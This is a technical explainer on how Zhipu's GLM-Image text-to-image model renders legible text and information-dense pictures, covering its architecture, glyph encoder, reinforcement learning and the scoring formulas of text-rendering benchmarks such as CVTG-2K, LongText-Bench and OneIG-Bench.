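# How well GLM-Image renders text and knowledge-heavy images

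## What is GLM-Image, and which two abilities are in question?

GLM-Image is a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description called a prompt. The Chinese company Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, released it on 14 January 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training) and run it on their own machines. Zhipu presented it as especially good at putting readable text into pictures and at making pictures dense with information, such as slides and science diagrams. In Zhipu's own results, GLM-Image came first on a standard test of short texts, but it scored near zero for both text and knowledge on a later, Microsoft-led test of slides, charts and scientific figures.

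### The release

Zhipu used the name Zhipu AI outside China until a rebranding in 2025, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026). Its image model, GLM-Image, has 16 billion parameters in two parts. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference*, an autoregressive generator with 9 billion parameters, developed from Zhipu's language model GLM-4, first plans what the picture will contain and where. A diffusion decoder with 7 billion parameters then turns the plan into the finished image. Zhipu says it trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, although the detailed description in the announcement from Huawei's software community, MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026), mentions only the autoregressive part.

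Franzen (2026), in *Z.ai's open source GLM-Image beats Google's Nano Banana Pro*, an article for the technology site VentureBeat, noticed that one download site listed the model under the MIT licence and another under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model's repository page, Zhipu's *GLM-Image*, explains at least part of the mismatch. The MIT licence covers the model as a whole, and Apache 2.0 covers some components that Zhipu took from an earlier project, X-Omni. Both licences allow commercial use and modification. *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the training data as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check how many slides, posters or diagrams it contained. "Open-weight" is therefore a more exact description than "open-source", the term Zhipu prefers.

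### How diffusion models make pictures, and why they misspell

Most well-known image generators of recent years are diffusion models. Engineers train them by adding varying amounts of random noise, like the static on an old television, to real pictures with captions. The network receives the noisy picture and the caption and learns to estimate what to remove. In rectified flow, a version common among recent models, the noisy picture is a mixture of (1 − *t*) parts picture and *t* parts noise, for some number *t* between 0 and 1, and the network learns the direction from one to the other. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at *t* = 1 and moves towards *t* = 0 in a series of steps, with the prompt steering each one. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a Microsoft team's paper about its own small generator, lists 50 steps for a typical large model and between 4 and 8 for several models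 tuned for speed.

These steps usually work on a compressed version of the picture rather than its pixels. Stable Diffusion popularised this method, called latent diffusion, which takes less computation. A separate network compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the model removes noise from that grid, and the separate network then expands the result into pixels. In *Mage-Flow*'s design, the grid is 16 times smaller than the picture in each direction, with 128 numbers in every cell.

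The method suits fur, clouds and faces, where many slightly different results are acceptable. Text allows much less variation, and several features of the usual design make it harder to render. The prompt normally reaches the image network through a text encoder, which breaks words into chunks of several letters and converts each chunk into a list of numbers. Those numbers contain much more information about a word's meaning than its spelling. Training also averages the error over the whole picture, so a missing stroke in a small caption barely changes the average, even when it turns one word into another. Compression makes small lettering harder still, because on a grid like *Mage-Flow*'s, a letter 16 pixels high spans about one row of cells.

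Franzen offers another explanation, that a diffusion model has to work out the composition and the fine texture at the same time and may stop following an instruction, such as where to put a line of text, while it refines the pixels. He gives no measurements of this, but Zhipu describes a similar fault in its documentation page, *GLM-Image*, where it promises an improvement in "forgetting characters while writing".

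Misspelling is not an inherent limit of diffusion, however. Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters, and Qwen (2025) had already advertised its ability to render multi-line layouts and whole paragraphs of text five months before GLM-Image appeared. If GLM-Image does write well, its departure from pure diffusion may be one reason, but a model can write well without that departure.

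### What an autoregressive model does differently

An autoregressive model builds its output in sequence. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, appends the new token and predicts again. Pictures need some preparation before this can work. A tokenizer divides the image into patches and replaces each patch with an entry from a fixed codebook, so that the picture becomes a string of codes. If the codes are *z*₁, *z*₂, … *z*ₙ and the prompt is *c*, the model gives the picture the probability

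p(*z*₁ | *c*) × p(*z*₂ | *z*₁, *c*) × … × p(*z*ₙ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ₋₁, *c*).

Every factor depends on the prompt and on all the codes already chosen. When the model reaches the lower half of a poster, its input includes the codes for the title at the top, which helps keep the poster consistent. A generator that began as a language model has also already been trained on a great deal of text and instructions, unlike an image network trained from scratch.

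Generating an image autoregressively from codebook tokens has two drawbacks. The codebook has a limited number of entries and discards fine detail, which makes thin strokes hard to reproduce, and an early mistake stays in the sequence and affects what follows. These drawbacks are the reason for using a hybrid. According to Zhipu's documentation, the autoregressive part of GLM-Image interprets the instructions and composes the picture, while the diffusion decoder produces fine detail and the strokes of letters, with help from a small module that encodes the requested text.

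Autoregression alone does not make a model spell well either. Janus-Pro, an older open model that also generates images through an autoregressive network, scores near zero on long English text in *Mage-Flow*'s results, so a model's broad family is a poor guide to how well it renders text.

### Two abilities, one of them double

Text rendering means drawing the requested words inside an image so that they are legible and correctly spelled. Because the prompt specifies the words, a person or a text-recognition program can check the result using only the prompt and the image. For example, one sample prompt in Zhipu's documentation asks for a fashion poster with the brand name "BURBERRY" in large white type at the bottom. The task gets harder as the passages get longer or more numerous. The script also affects the difficulty, since Chinese has thousands of characters, some of which differ by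 a single stroke.

A knowledge-heavy image, such as a diagram or an infographic, is correct only if its facts, labels and relations are correct. Checking the spelling and lettering is not enough, because a diagram of the water cycle could render the word "evaporation" perfectly but place it beside an arrow that runs from a cloud down to the ground.

Zhipu uses the category more loosely. Its documentation counts posters, slides and popular-science diagrams as "knowledge-intensive" scenarios, although a poster for a clothing brand contains hardly any facts. Some of what Zhipu calls knowledge-intensive is therefore text rendering and layout.

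Even in the strict sense, "knowledge" covers two tasks. The first is to draw facts stated in the prompt, such as the stages of a process or the figures for a chart. The model has to include them all and attach each to the right thing. The second is to supply facts that the prompt omits. Google makes a similar distinction in *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, its announcement of a rival image model, which describes infographics based on "the content you provide or facts from the real world". One of its sample prompts is for an infographic on how to make elaichi chai, a cardamom tea, and includes no ingredients or steps, so the model has to get the recipe from elsewhere. If the user pasted in the full recipe, the model would have more text to render and lay out but would need no culinary knowledge.

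Zhipu's documentation gives three sample prompts, for a portrait, a social-media cover and the fashion poster. They describe the picture item by item and include most of the words to be written, which leaves little for the model to supply. None is for a scientific diagram, though Zhipu recommends the model for such diagrams on the same page.

In his article, Franzen asked GLM-Image and Google's Nano Banana Pro for an infographic labelling all the major constellations visible from the United States on 14 January 2026, with faded pictures of their namesakes behind the lines. By his estimate, GLM-Image delivered 20% or less of what he had specified, while Nano Banana Pro handled the request well. He attributes much of the difference to the Google model's connection to web search, which GLM-Image lacks, and concludes that GLM-Image probably needs far more specific instructions about what to write.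 That is plausible, but a single prompt judged by eye cannot establish it. The request required both knowledge and rendering, so GLM-Image may have failed because it lacked the facts or because it could not fit so many labelled drawings into one picture. A prompt that listed the constellations and their positions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

An image model can get facts that the prompt omits from search or from what it learned in training, but GLM-Image has only its training when it works alone. A common workaround is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands a short request into a detailed description before the image model starts. The language model supplies the recipe or the list of constellations, and the image model only has to draw what it receives. A good result on a test of omitted facts may then be due more to the language model than to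 the image model.

### What Zhipu claims

Zhipu claims that GLM-Image is on par with mainstream latent diffusion models in general image quality and has "significant advantages" over them in text rendering and knowledge-intensive generation.

Zhipu's claim about general image quality is, if anything, slightly generous. Its repository page includes a table of general tests, most of which measure how closely a picture follows its prompt, and GLM-Image trails Qwen-Image in every column. Zhipu also claims an advantage in text rendering and knowledge-heavy images, but doesn't say how large it is. For text rendering, the documentation cites two public tests and says that GLM-Image ranks first among open models on both. It cites no test for knowledge. One of the text tests includes slides and posters, but it measures whether the words are accurate, not whether a diagram is correct.

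### The rivals

The comparisons that matter most involve six other models.

| Model | Maker | Released | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | August 2025 | Open-weight |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Alibaba | December 2025 | Open-weight |
| Z-Image | Alibaba | November 2025 | Open-weight |
| Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | December 2025 | Closed |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Closed |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | November 2025 | Closed |

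Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. Qwen-Image-2512 is an update of Qwen-Image, and Z-Image is a much smaller design with 6 billion parameters, so GLM-Image is between Alibaba's two lines in size. Zhipu's table of general tests includes only an earlier version of OpenAI's model, which was already out of date in January 2026. OpenAI had released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, another article in The Batch.

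Zhipu's tables list Google's model as "Nano Banana 2.0", a name that does not appear in Google's announcements. This is Nano Banana Pro, formally Gemini 3 Pro Image. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Nano Banana Pro aka gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, reported its release on 20 November 2025. Franzen equates the two names, writing "Nano Banana 2.0 aka Pro". Zhipu also uses the name Nano Banana Pro in the text of its documentation, as the leading example of the kind of model that GLM-Image is meant to be.

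The scores are also good evidence that the model Zhipu calls "Nano Banana 2.0" is the one *Mage-Flow* calls "Nano-Banana-Pro". Apart from rounding, the two sets of figures match on both text tests and on DPG-Bench, which measures how well a picture matches a detailed prompt (both report 87.16). They differ only on OneIG, a broader test of image generation, and by no more than 0.003. Such close agreement suggests that the Microsoft team reused most of the figures instead of measuring them again, so the match is not evidence that the scores are right.

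Nano Banana 2 is a later model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Google announced it on 26 February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*), six weeks after the release of GLM-Image, so it cannot be the model in Zhipu's January tables. Some later papers use "Nano-Banana-2.0" for the February model, so readers have to check the date or the Gemini name beside the label.

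## How does GLM-Image turn a prompt into an image with readable text?

GLM-Image's autoregressive generator uses the whole prompt to generate a coarse plan of the picture, including the areas where text belongs. A small module called the glyph encoder takes only the words in quotation marks and passes them, character by character, to the diffusion decoder. The decoder produces the picture from the plan and these words, without receiving the prompt itself.

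A sample prompt on Zhipu's repository page, *GLM-Image*, is a good one to follow through the system. It describes a recipe card for a raspberry mousse cake, in the style of a food magazine. The title goes at the top left beside a photograph of the cake, the ingredients at the bottom left, four illustrated steps at the bottom right, and a bar with times and servings along the lower edge. Sixteen pieces of text appear in single quotation marks, from "Raspberry Mousse Cake Recipe Guide" to "Servings: 8", totaling 344 characters including spaces. The accompanying code sets the image size to 1,152 pixels wide and 1,024 high.

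The prompt supplies every quantity and instruction, so the task requires no knowledge of baking. The model must still spell sixteen strings correctly and put each one beside the right picture. Zhipu strongly recommends using its language model GLM-4.7 to expand prompts first, but this one is already as detailed as an expanded prompt.

### Codes for what a patch shows

The generator's plan consists of semantic tokens. Each is a code for a patch of the image that records mainly what the patch shows and little of its fine detail. According to the model card, *GLM-Image*, the tokenizer that defines these codes uses weights that Zhipu took from X-Omni, an image generator made by a team at the Chinese company Tencent.

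For *X-Omni*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from SigLIP 2, an existing network that turns pictures into numerical descriptions of their content. They added a codebook of 16,384 entries and trained the resulting tokenizer by connecting it to a small language model and giving the pair image-understanding tasks. This training favored codes that helped the language model work out what was in the picture, and it did not require the original pixels to be recoverable from those codes.

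Reconstruction tokens, the main alternative to semantic tokens, come from a tokenizer trained to recover the original image. For a patch of the recipe card that shows part of a raspberry, a reconstruction token would have to preserve the shade of red and the position of the highlight, while a semantic token can represent something closer to "surface of a raspberry".

Text is a harder case for semantic tokens because they have to preserve its spelling. They do seem to preserve much of it. X-Omni also uses its tokens to interpret images, and Geng and colleagues report that it scores 704 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, compared with 622 for LLaVA-OneVision, a model built only for understanding images. X-Omni could not have achieved this if its tokens recorded only that text was present, without recording what was written.

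Zhipu's technical blog gives training loss as a reason for choosing semantic tokens. With models of similar size, the loss was about 3 for semantic tokens and about 7 for reconstruction tokens. This loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 3 corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens (*e*³ ≈ 20), and a loss of 7 to choosing among about 1,100. Guessing at random among 16,384 tokens would give a loss of 9.7.

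The semantic codes were therefore much easier to predict, which probably does make training faster and more stable. It is weak evidence that the pictures are better. Let *x* be a picture and *z* the codes that the tokenizer assigns to it. Since the picture determines the codes,

−log p(*x*) = −log p(*z*) − log p(*x* | *z*).

The training loss measures only the first term on the right. The second is the work left to the decoder, which must produce a particular picture from its codes. A tokenizer that discards detail lowers the first term and raises the second. With a single-entry codebook, the loss would be zero because the next code would always be certain, but the plan would contain no information. Losses per token are also hard to compare when tokenizers have codebooks of different sizes or patches that cover different areas. A better test would give each kind of token its own decoder and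 compare the finished pictures, including their spelling.

### A small plan, then a full one

The generator first writes a preview of the plan in about 256 tokens, then writes the full plan in 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for the usual range of image sizes. The Decoder reports that Zhipu uses this approach because the model became harder to control when it generated high-resolution images directly. The preview sets the basic layout before the generator adds detail.

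Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts the model, publishes code for running it. In that code, each token of the full plan covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture. The recipe card is 1,152 pixels wide and 1,024 high, so its full plan has 36 columns and 32 rows, or 36 × 32 = 1,152 tokens. A square picture 1,024 pixels on a side needs 1,024 tokens, and one 2,048 pixels on a side needs 4,096.

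The preview has nearly the same proportions as the picture but a roughly constant number of tokens. For a full plan of *h* rows and *w* columns, the code gives the preview 16√(*h*/*w*) rows and 16√(*w*/*h*) columns, both rounded down. The recipe card's preview has 15 rows and 16 columns, or 240 tokens. The generator writes 1,392 tokens in all for the card, plus an end marker.

Each preview token covers about 72 by 68 pixels of the finished card. That is fine enough to place the title, the ingredient list and the four step boxes, but too coarse to spell "Gelatin sheets 10g" in ordinary type. The generator then writes the full plan with the preview in its context, as a language model continues a text from an outline. The Hugging Face pipeline code discards the preview tokens once the generator has finished, so the decoder never receives them and they affect the picture only through the tokens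 that came after them.

Even the full plan is coarse. The configuration in Hugging Face's *GlmImage* shows that the tokenizer works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the plan's grid of 36 by 32 patches corresponds to a picture of 576 by 512 pixels, effectively half the width and height of the finished card. A letter 16 pixels high in the finished card is only 8 pixels high at that scale, close to the limit of legibility. Each code is one choice out of 16,384, or 14 bits, so the full plan holds at most 16,128 bits, about 2 kilobytes, compared with about 3.5 megabytes for the uncompressed card.

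This stage is also partly random. By default, the generator keeps the most probable codes until their probabilities add up to 75%, then draws one of them at random. In *Text generation quality is low with diffusers*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user who complained of poor lettering was told that occasional wrong letters are normal for an autoregressive model and that generating several images may help. That explanation is incomplete, because diffusion models also start from random noise. Generating several images is sensible advice, but a user who needs sixteen correct strings in one picture must get them all right in the same attempt.

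### From the plan to the pixels

The diffusion decoder uses flow matching, the family of methods that includes the rectified flow described earlier, and the sample code runs it for 50 steps. For the recipe card, the compressed picture is a grid of 144 by 128 cells, each holding 16 numbers. The decoder groups the cells two by two into 72 × 64 = 4,608 patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the final card.

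The plan has 36 × 32 tokens, so the pipeline copies each one into a two-by-two block to give every patch a token for its position. Zhipu describes the decoder as joining the two by channel, meaning that it appends the token's numbers to the patch's numbers. The published code uses addition instead. The two methods are equivalent when a linear layer follows the joining, because multiplying the joined list [*x*; *z*] by a matrix gives *W*₁*x* + *W*₂*z*, where *x* holds the patch's numbers and *z* the token's.

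This lets the plan control the layout closely. At every step, each patch of the picture has the token for its own position, such as the lower left corner, so the decoder does not have to infer which part of the plan applies to which part of the picture.

In Hugging Face's pipeline code, the decoder receives the noisy picture, the plan, the encoded quotations, the denoising step number, and the picture's size and cropping, but not the prompt. This avoids the need for a large text encoder, but the plan must already contain everything the prompt asked for apart from the quoted words. If the generator left the fourth step box out of the plan, the decoder would still receive the words "Decorate with raspberries and mint" but would have no instruction to make a box for them. In a science diagram, the decoder gets an arrow's direction and the object it points to only from the plan.

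At each step the decoder makes two estimates of the direction to move in. One, *v*₁, uses the plan and the encoded quotations, and the other, *v*₀, uses neither. The pipeline combines them as

*v* = *v*₀ + 1.5 (*v*₁ − *v*₀),

which exaggerates by half whatever difference the plan and the words make. Many diffusion models use this technique, called classifier-free guidance, to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. In GLM-Image it strengthens the plan and the requested text together, and the standard setting offers no way to strengthen the text alone.

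### How the quoted words reach the decoder

The second route exists because ordinary text encoders are poor at spelling. *Glyph-ByT5* (2024), the paper behind GLM-Image's glyph encoder, argued that an encoder for this job needs to represent individual characters and connect them with their shapes. The researchers started with ByT5, a language model that reads raw bytes instead of chunks of several letters. "Flour 150g" becomes ten bytes, one per character, while the heading "配料" ("ingredients") in Zhipu's Chinese version of the card becomes six, because a Chinese character usually takes three. They then trained the encoder on pairs of text and pictures of that text, which ordinary graphics software can produce in almost unlimited numbers by drawing any string in any font. *Glyph-ByT5* reported that adding the encoder to SDXL, a diffusion model of the time, greatly improved text accuracy,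 which had been below 20%.

GLM-Image's version of the encoder turns each byte into 1,472 numbers, according to the decoder configuration on Hugging Face. The encoded bytes join the 4,608 image patches in a single sequence. Attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate the items in its input, lets every patch use information from every byte. The encoder accepts up to 2,048 bytes per quotation by default, so even a long paragraph on a slide should fit.

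The pipeline must first find the quotations, using four simple search patterns. These cover straight single quotes, straight double quotes, curly double quotes, and the corner brackets 「」 used in Chinese and Japanese. The patterns don't take the surrounding sentence into account, and some ordinary punctuation makes them fail. The table shows what the published code does in several cases.

| Text in the prompt | What the glyph encoder receives |
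|---|---|
| 'Flour 150g' | Flour 150g |
| Step 1, with no marks | Nothing |
| ‘Flour 150g’, with curly single marks | Nothing |
| “OOTD,” | OOTD, with the comma |
| 'Grandma's Cake', 'Eggs 3' | "Grandma", then a comma and a space |

The fourth case comes from the prompt for a social-media cover in Zhipu's documentation, *GLM-Image*, which puts the comma inside the quotation marks, as is usual in American English. In the fifth, the code treats the apostrophe in "Grandma's" as a closing quotation mark. It then pairs the remaining marks wrongly and extracts the text between the quotations instead of the quotations themselves. If a recipe card's text is in single quotation marks, one apostrophe near the top could keep every ingredient below it from reaching the decoder. Straight double marks avoid the problem. Zhipu's paid service may prepare prompts differently, so these results apply to people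 who run the published code.

If a prompt contains no recognised quotation, the glyph encoder receives an empty string. The model can still render text, because the generator receives the full prompt and can plan patches of lettering, but the decoder then has only that plan to guide the spelling. For example, the recipe prompt mentions "Step 1" to "Step 4" without quotation marks, so if these labels appear on the card, their spelling comes from the plan alone.

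The model card tells users to put all text for rendering in quotation marks, and vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-Image*, a guide to running the model on the serving program vLLM, repeats the instruction. The notes on the repository page omit it. Testing GLM-Image without the quotation marks would leave half of its text system unused. At least one adaptation leaves out the encoder. *GLM-Image — Core AI*, a version on Hugging Face for Apple computers, therefore warns users to avoid quoted text.

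The code also shows that the glyph encoder encodes each of the sixteen strings separately and joins the results end to end, without coordinates or any other sign of where each string belongs. The decoder receives the spellings of "Eggs 3" and "Sugar 120g", but has to infer from the plan which patches should show each one. This is probably easy on a poster with one large title, but it may be much harder on a crowded diagram with twenty short labels of similar length.

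### Rewards for each part

After the main training, Zhipu trained the two parts further by reinforcement learning. In this method a model produces several outputs, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Zhipu used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) for the generator. For each prompt the model makes a group of outputs with rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G, and each output receives an advantage

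*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, but limits how far a single update can go. With 16 pictures per prompt, as in X-Omni, a draft of the recipe card with fifteen correct strings would have a positive advantage if the group averaged twelve, but a negative one if every other draft had all sixteen right.

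The decoder needs a variant called flow-GRPO. A flow-matching decoder normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so there are no choices for training to make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the steps so that training can favour the paths that led to better pictures.

Zhipu trains the two parts with different rewards. It rewards the generator for attractive pictures, agreement with the prompt, and accurate text, which it checks with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in the finished image and compares it with the request. It rewards the decoder for faithful detail and accurate text, also using OCR. These rewards fit each part's role, since a missing caption is usually a fault in the generator's plan, while a missing stroke is usually a fault in the decoding. Both parts are therefore trained towards something very close to what most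 text tests measure, which matters when judging how far those scores carry over to other tasks.

Geng and colleagues give the best account of why reinforcement learning is useful in a model of this type. During ordinary training, the decoder in their model, X-Omni, learned from codes that the tokenizer extracted from real pictures. In use, it receives codes that the generator produces, which contain mistakes and odd combinations never found in codes from real pictures. Before reinforcement learning, X-Omni often produced incorrect text and distorted bodies. The team then kept the decoder fixed and trained the generator for 200 steps on rewards for the decoded images, including the combined judgement of two OCR programs. The results soon surpassed those of the earlier model, even when the team kept the best of several images from that model. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the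 generator to produce codes that this decoder could use, as well as making good outputs more frequent.

Zhipu calls its version "decoupled" because the generator and decoder receive separate feedback. This makes it easier to direct a reward at the part responsible for a fault. A possible drawback is that neither part learns directly from the other's errors, though a reward for the finished picture still gives the generator some indirect information about the decoder.

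### Which part does the spelling?

Zhipu's release contains no experiment that isolates how much the plan, the glyph encoder or the reinforcement learning adds to text accuracy. The repository page says that the glyph encoder improves text rendering "significantly", but gives no score for the model without it.

X-Omni offers some indirect evidence that a plan made of semantic tokens can account for much of a model's accuracy in rendering text. The paper describes no glyph encoder, yet its system scored 0.900 in English and 0.814 in Chinese on LongText-Bench, a test of longer passages on which 1 is a perfect score. FLUX.1-dev, the diffusion model that X-Omni adapted as its decoder, scored 0.607 and 0.005 on its own. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training that turned FLUX.1-dev into a decoder, but the result is still a reason not to assume that GLM-Image's spelling comes from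 its glyph encoder. The encoder may matter most for small type and complicated characters, where a plan with one token per 32 by 32 pixels helps least.

An outsider could measure this with little effort, because the published pipeline accepts a ready-made plan. They could generate one plan for the recipe card and decode it twice, once with the quoted strings and once with an empty string. Deleting the quotation marks from the prompt would be a worse test, because the marks are also part of the generator's input and removing them might change the plan.

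*Planning and Rendering in Concert* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence about how planning and rendering fit together. It describes DuetGen, a later system with a related design, which joins an autoregressive planner of 2 billion parameters to a diffusion model. The planner writes an explicit list of boxes rather than semantic tokens. Each box has four coordinates and the words that belong inside it. The diffusion model receives the planner's internal representations of the prompt and this list. For the recipe card, such a list would tie "Eggs 3" to a particular box.

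The team trained the planner in different ways and tested each version on CVTG-2K prompts that each ask for four pieces of text. CVTG-2K is a test of images with several separate texts. Word accuracy is the share of requested words that a text-recognition program finds correctly written. Box agreement is the overlap between the planned and rendered text boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

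| Training of the planner | Word accuracy | Box agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its original training | 0.703 | 0.489 |
| Joint with the renderer, no coordinate training | 0.683 | 0.347 |
| Joint with the renderer, plus coordinate training | 0.831 | 0.918 |
| Separate, 2 billion parameters | 0.634 | 0.659 |
| Separate, 9 billion parameters | 0.694 | 0.719 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger planner cannot replace joint training, and the last three rows support this conclusion. The small planner trained together with the renderer beat a separately trained one more than four times its size. But joint training helped only with an additional objective that made the planner's representations encode the position of each box. Without that objective, it did slightly worse than leaving the planner alone.

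DuetGen's published comparisons do not include GLM-Image, so these results apply to it only by analogy. Zhipu uses reinforcement learning to train GLM-Image's two parts separately, which looks like the weaker arrangement in the table. But every token in GLM-Image's plan already has a fixed position, and the decoder receives each token at the matching place. GLM-Image therefore has less need to learn where things go than a system that has to extract positions from a list of numbers.

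Two other experiments tested changes to rendering, both using a set of synthetic images with styled text. In the first, the team made errors inside text boxes count 1.2 times as much as errors elsewhere during training. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 69.9%, while larger weights gave smaller gains. This fits the explanation that ordinary diffusion training gives lettering too little weight because it occupies so little of the picture. In the second, the team strengthened the attention between the patches inside each box and the words assigned to that box during the middle of rendering. This raised accuracy from 61.7% to 69.9% without retraining.

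GLM-Image's decoder could not use the second technique as it stands, because its input doesn't link each string to a region. The decoder gets the spellings from one route and the positions from the other, and has to match them itself. If GLM-Image spells short texts well but omits or swaps labels on crowded pages, errors in this matching are one plausible cause.

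## How is text inside a generated image scored?

The standard tests of text in generated images use similar procedures. The model draws pictures from prompts that state the words to write, a reading program extracts whatever text it finds, and a formula compares that text with the request. The tests check whether the requested words appear somewhere in the picture, not where they appear, so a model loses no points for swapping labels. Zhipu cites two of these tests for GLM-Image, CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench. A third, OneIG-Bench, covers text as one of a broader set of abilities.

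### CVTG-2K: short texts in several places

*Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation* (Tai, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVTG-2K, a set of 2,000 English prompts, together with TextCrafter, a method for improving the lettering of an existing image model. The team used OpenAI's language model o1-mini to write the prompts, instructing it to imagine a scene and then the text that might appear there, to use common words and simple punctuation, and to keep each prompt within 77 words. A typical prompt describes a travel brochure with the title "Explore Now", the destination "Sunny Beach", the offer "All Inclusive", the price "299 USD" and the contact line "Book Today".

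Every prompt includes two to five separate texts to be drawn, most often three or four. The texts in a prompt total 8.10 words, or 39.47 characters, on average. The raspberry recipe card has nearly nine times as many characters. Half of the prompts also specify a size, colour or font for the lettering. The instructions to o1-mini allow single quotation marks only around the text to be drawn, which should keep out most of the apostrophes that GLM-Image's published code mishandles.

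An OCR program, PPOCR-v4, reads each picture and returns a list of words. The scoring program takes the quoted strings from the prompt, puts them in lower case and splits them at the spaces. Let *w*₁, …, *w*_N be all the requested words in the test, and *O*ᵢ the list of words read from the picture that should contain *w*ᵢ. Then

word accuracy = (number of words *w*ᵢ that occur in *O*ᵢ) / *N*.

NED, short for normalized edit distance, gives partial credit. For each requested word, the program picks the most similar word *v*ᵢ in *O*ᵢ and counts the edit distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It then averages over the words:

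NED = (1/*N*) × Σ [1 − *d*(*w*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) / max(length of *w*ᵢ, length of *v*ᵢ)].

Despite the name, this is a measure of similarity, and 1 is a perfect score.

Suppose a prompt asks for "Raspberry Mousse" and the model draws "Rasberry Mousse". One of the two words is right, so word accuracy is 0.5. The published formula for NED scores each word separately and averages the scores. "Rasberry" is one insertion away from the nine-letter target, so it scores 1 − 1/9 = 0.889. "Mousse" scores 1, which makes NED 0.944. If the model had left out "Raspberry" altogether, word accuracy would still be 0.5, but NED would drop to roughly 0.5. A model with high NED and much lower word accuracy is therefore probably misspelling words slightly rather than omitting them.

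Both averages are taken over words, so a model with a word accuracy of 0.9 may produce far fewer than 90% of its pictures without a mistake. If errors were independent across words, only 43% of pictures with eight words would be error-free (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Real errors tend to cluster in the harder pictures, which would make that share higher. Clustering also widens the margin of error. With about 16,200 words, the margin around a score of 0.9 would be about ±0.005 if the words were independent, and it must be wider in practice. Gaps of a few thousandths between models are therefore very little evidence that one is better.

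*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that every system's CVTG-2K results get worse as the number of texts in an image rises. Tai and colleagues also assembled CVTG-Hard, a set of 400 prompts consisting of the most difficult CVTG-2K prompts and their Chinese translations. Qwen-Image's word accuracy was 0.829 on CVTG-2K and 0.631 on the English part of CVTG-Hard, although the hard prompts contain only slightly more text. The Chinese part compares whole strings instead of words because Chinese has no spaces between words.

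The third CVTG-2K measure, CLIPScore, is about the picture as a whole. It relies on CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, arranged so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. With *f* standing for that conversion, scaled to length 1,

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(0, *f*(picture) · *f*(caption)),

where the caption is the prompt with "A photo depicts" in front of it. CLIPScore is a poor guide to spelling. In the team's results, the older system AnyText wrote 18% of the words correctly and FLUX.1-dev 50%, yet their CLIPScores were almost equal, at 0.743 and 0.740.

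### LongText-Bench: longer passages in two languages

Geng and colleagues built LongText-Bench because the texts in existing tests were too short to show what their model X-Omni could do. It covers eight scenarios: signboards, labelled objects, printed materials, web pages, slides, posters, captions and dialogues. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote 20 prompts, half with shorter texts and half with longer ones, and the team then reviewed them by hand and adjusted the lengths. This gives 160 prompts in total. Tai and colleagues count 320 across two languages, so each language presumably has 160.

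Most of the shorter English texts have 10 to 30 words, and most of the longer ones have 30 to 50. The shorter Chinese texts usually have 20 to 40 characters, and the longer ones more than 60. The English texts average 158 characters, four times the average in CVTG-2K.

The model generates four images for each prompt to reduce the effect of luck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), then transcribes the text in them. Geng and colleagues found that its transcriptions of long texts did not preserve the order of the separate blocks. Edit distance would therefore penalize a poster with perfect text if the paragraphs were transcribed in the wrong order, so the team replaced it with a score called Text Accuracy. The paper gives no formula for this score. It is presumably the share of the requested text that appears in the transcription, in which case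 swapping two paragraphs on a slide would not lower the score.

### OneIG-Bench: text and reasoning among five parts

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) describes a test with five scores: alignment, text, reasoning, style and diversity. Alignment measures how well the picture follows the prompt, style measures how well it imitates a given look, and diversity measures how much several pictures from one prompt differ. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five, according to *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a paper about another image model.

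The text part has 200 prompts in English and the same 200 in Chinese, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B again reads the text in the images. The score combines *E*, the average number of edits needed per picture; *C*, the share of pictures whose text is entirely correct; and *W*, the share of words that are correct.

text score = 1 − min(φ, *E*) × (1 − *C*) × (1 − *W*) / φ

The constant φ is 100 for English and 50 for Chinese. For a single picture of "Rasberry Mousse", *E* is 1, *C* is 0 and *W* is 0.5, which gives 1 − 0.5/100 = 0.995. The same spelling mistake scores 0.5, 0.94 or 0.995, depending on the measure.

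The score is generous because it multiplies the three shortfalls together. Recraft V3, a commercial model, scored 0.795 in English even though it wrote only 27% to 43% of the words correctly, depending on prompt length. Capitalization explains some of the low word accuracy, because *OneIG-Bench* counts a wrong capital as an error, whereas CVTG-2K converts all text to lower case first.

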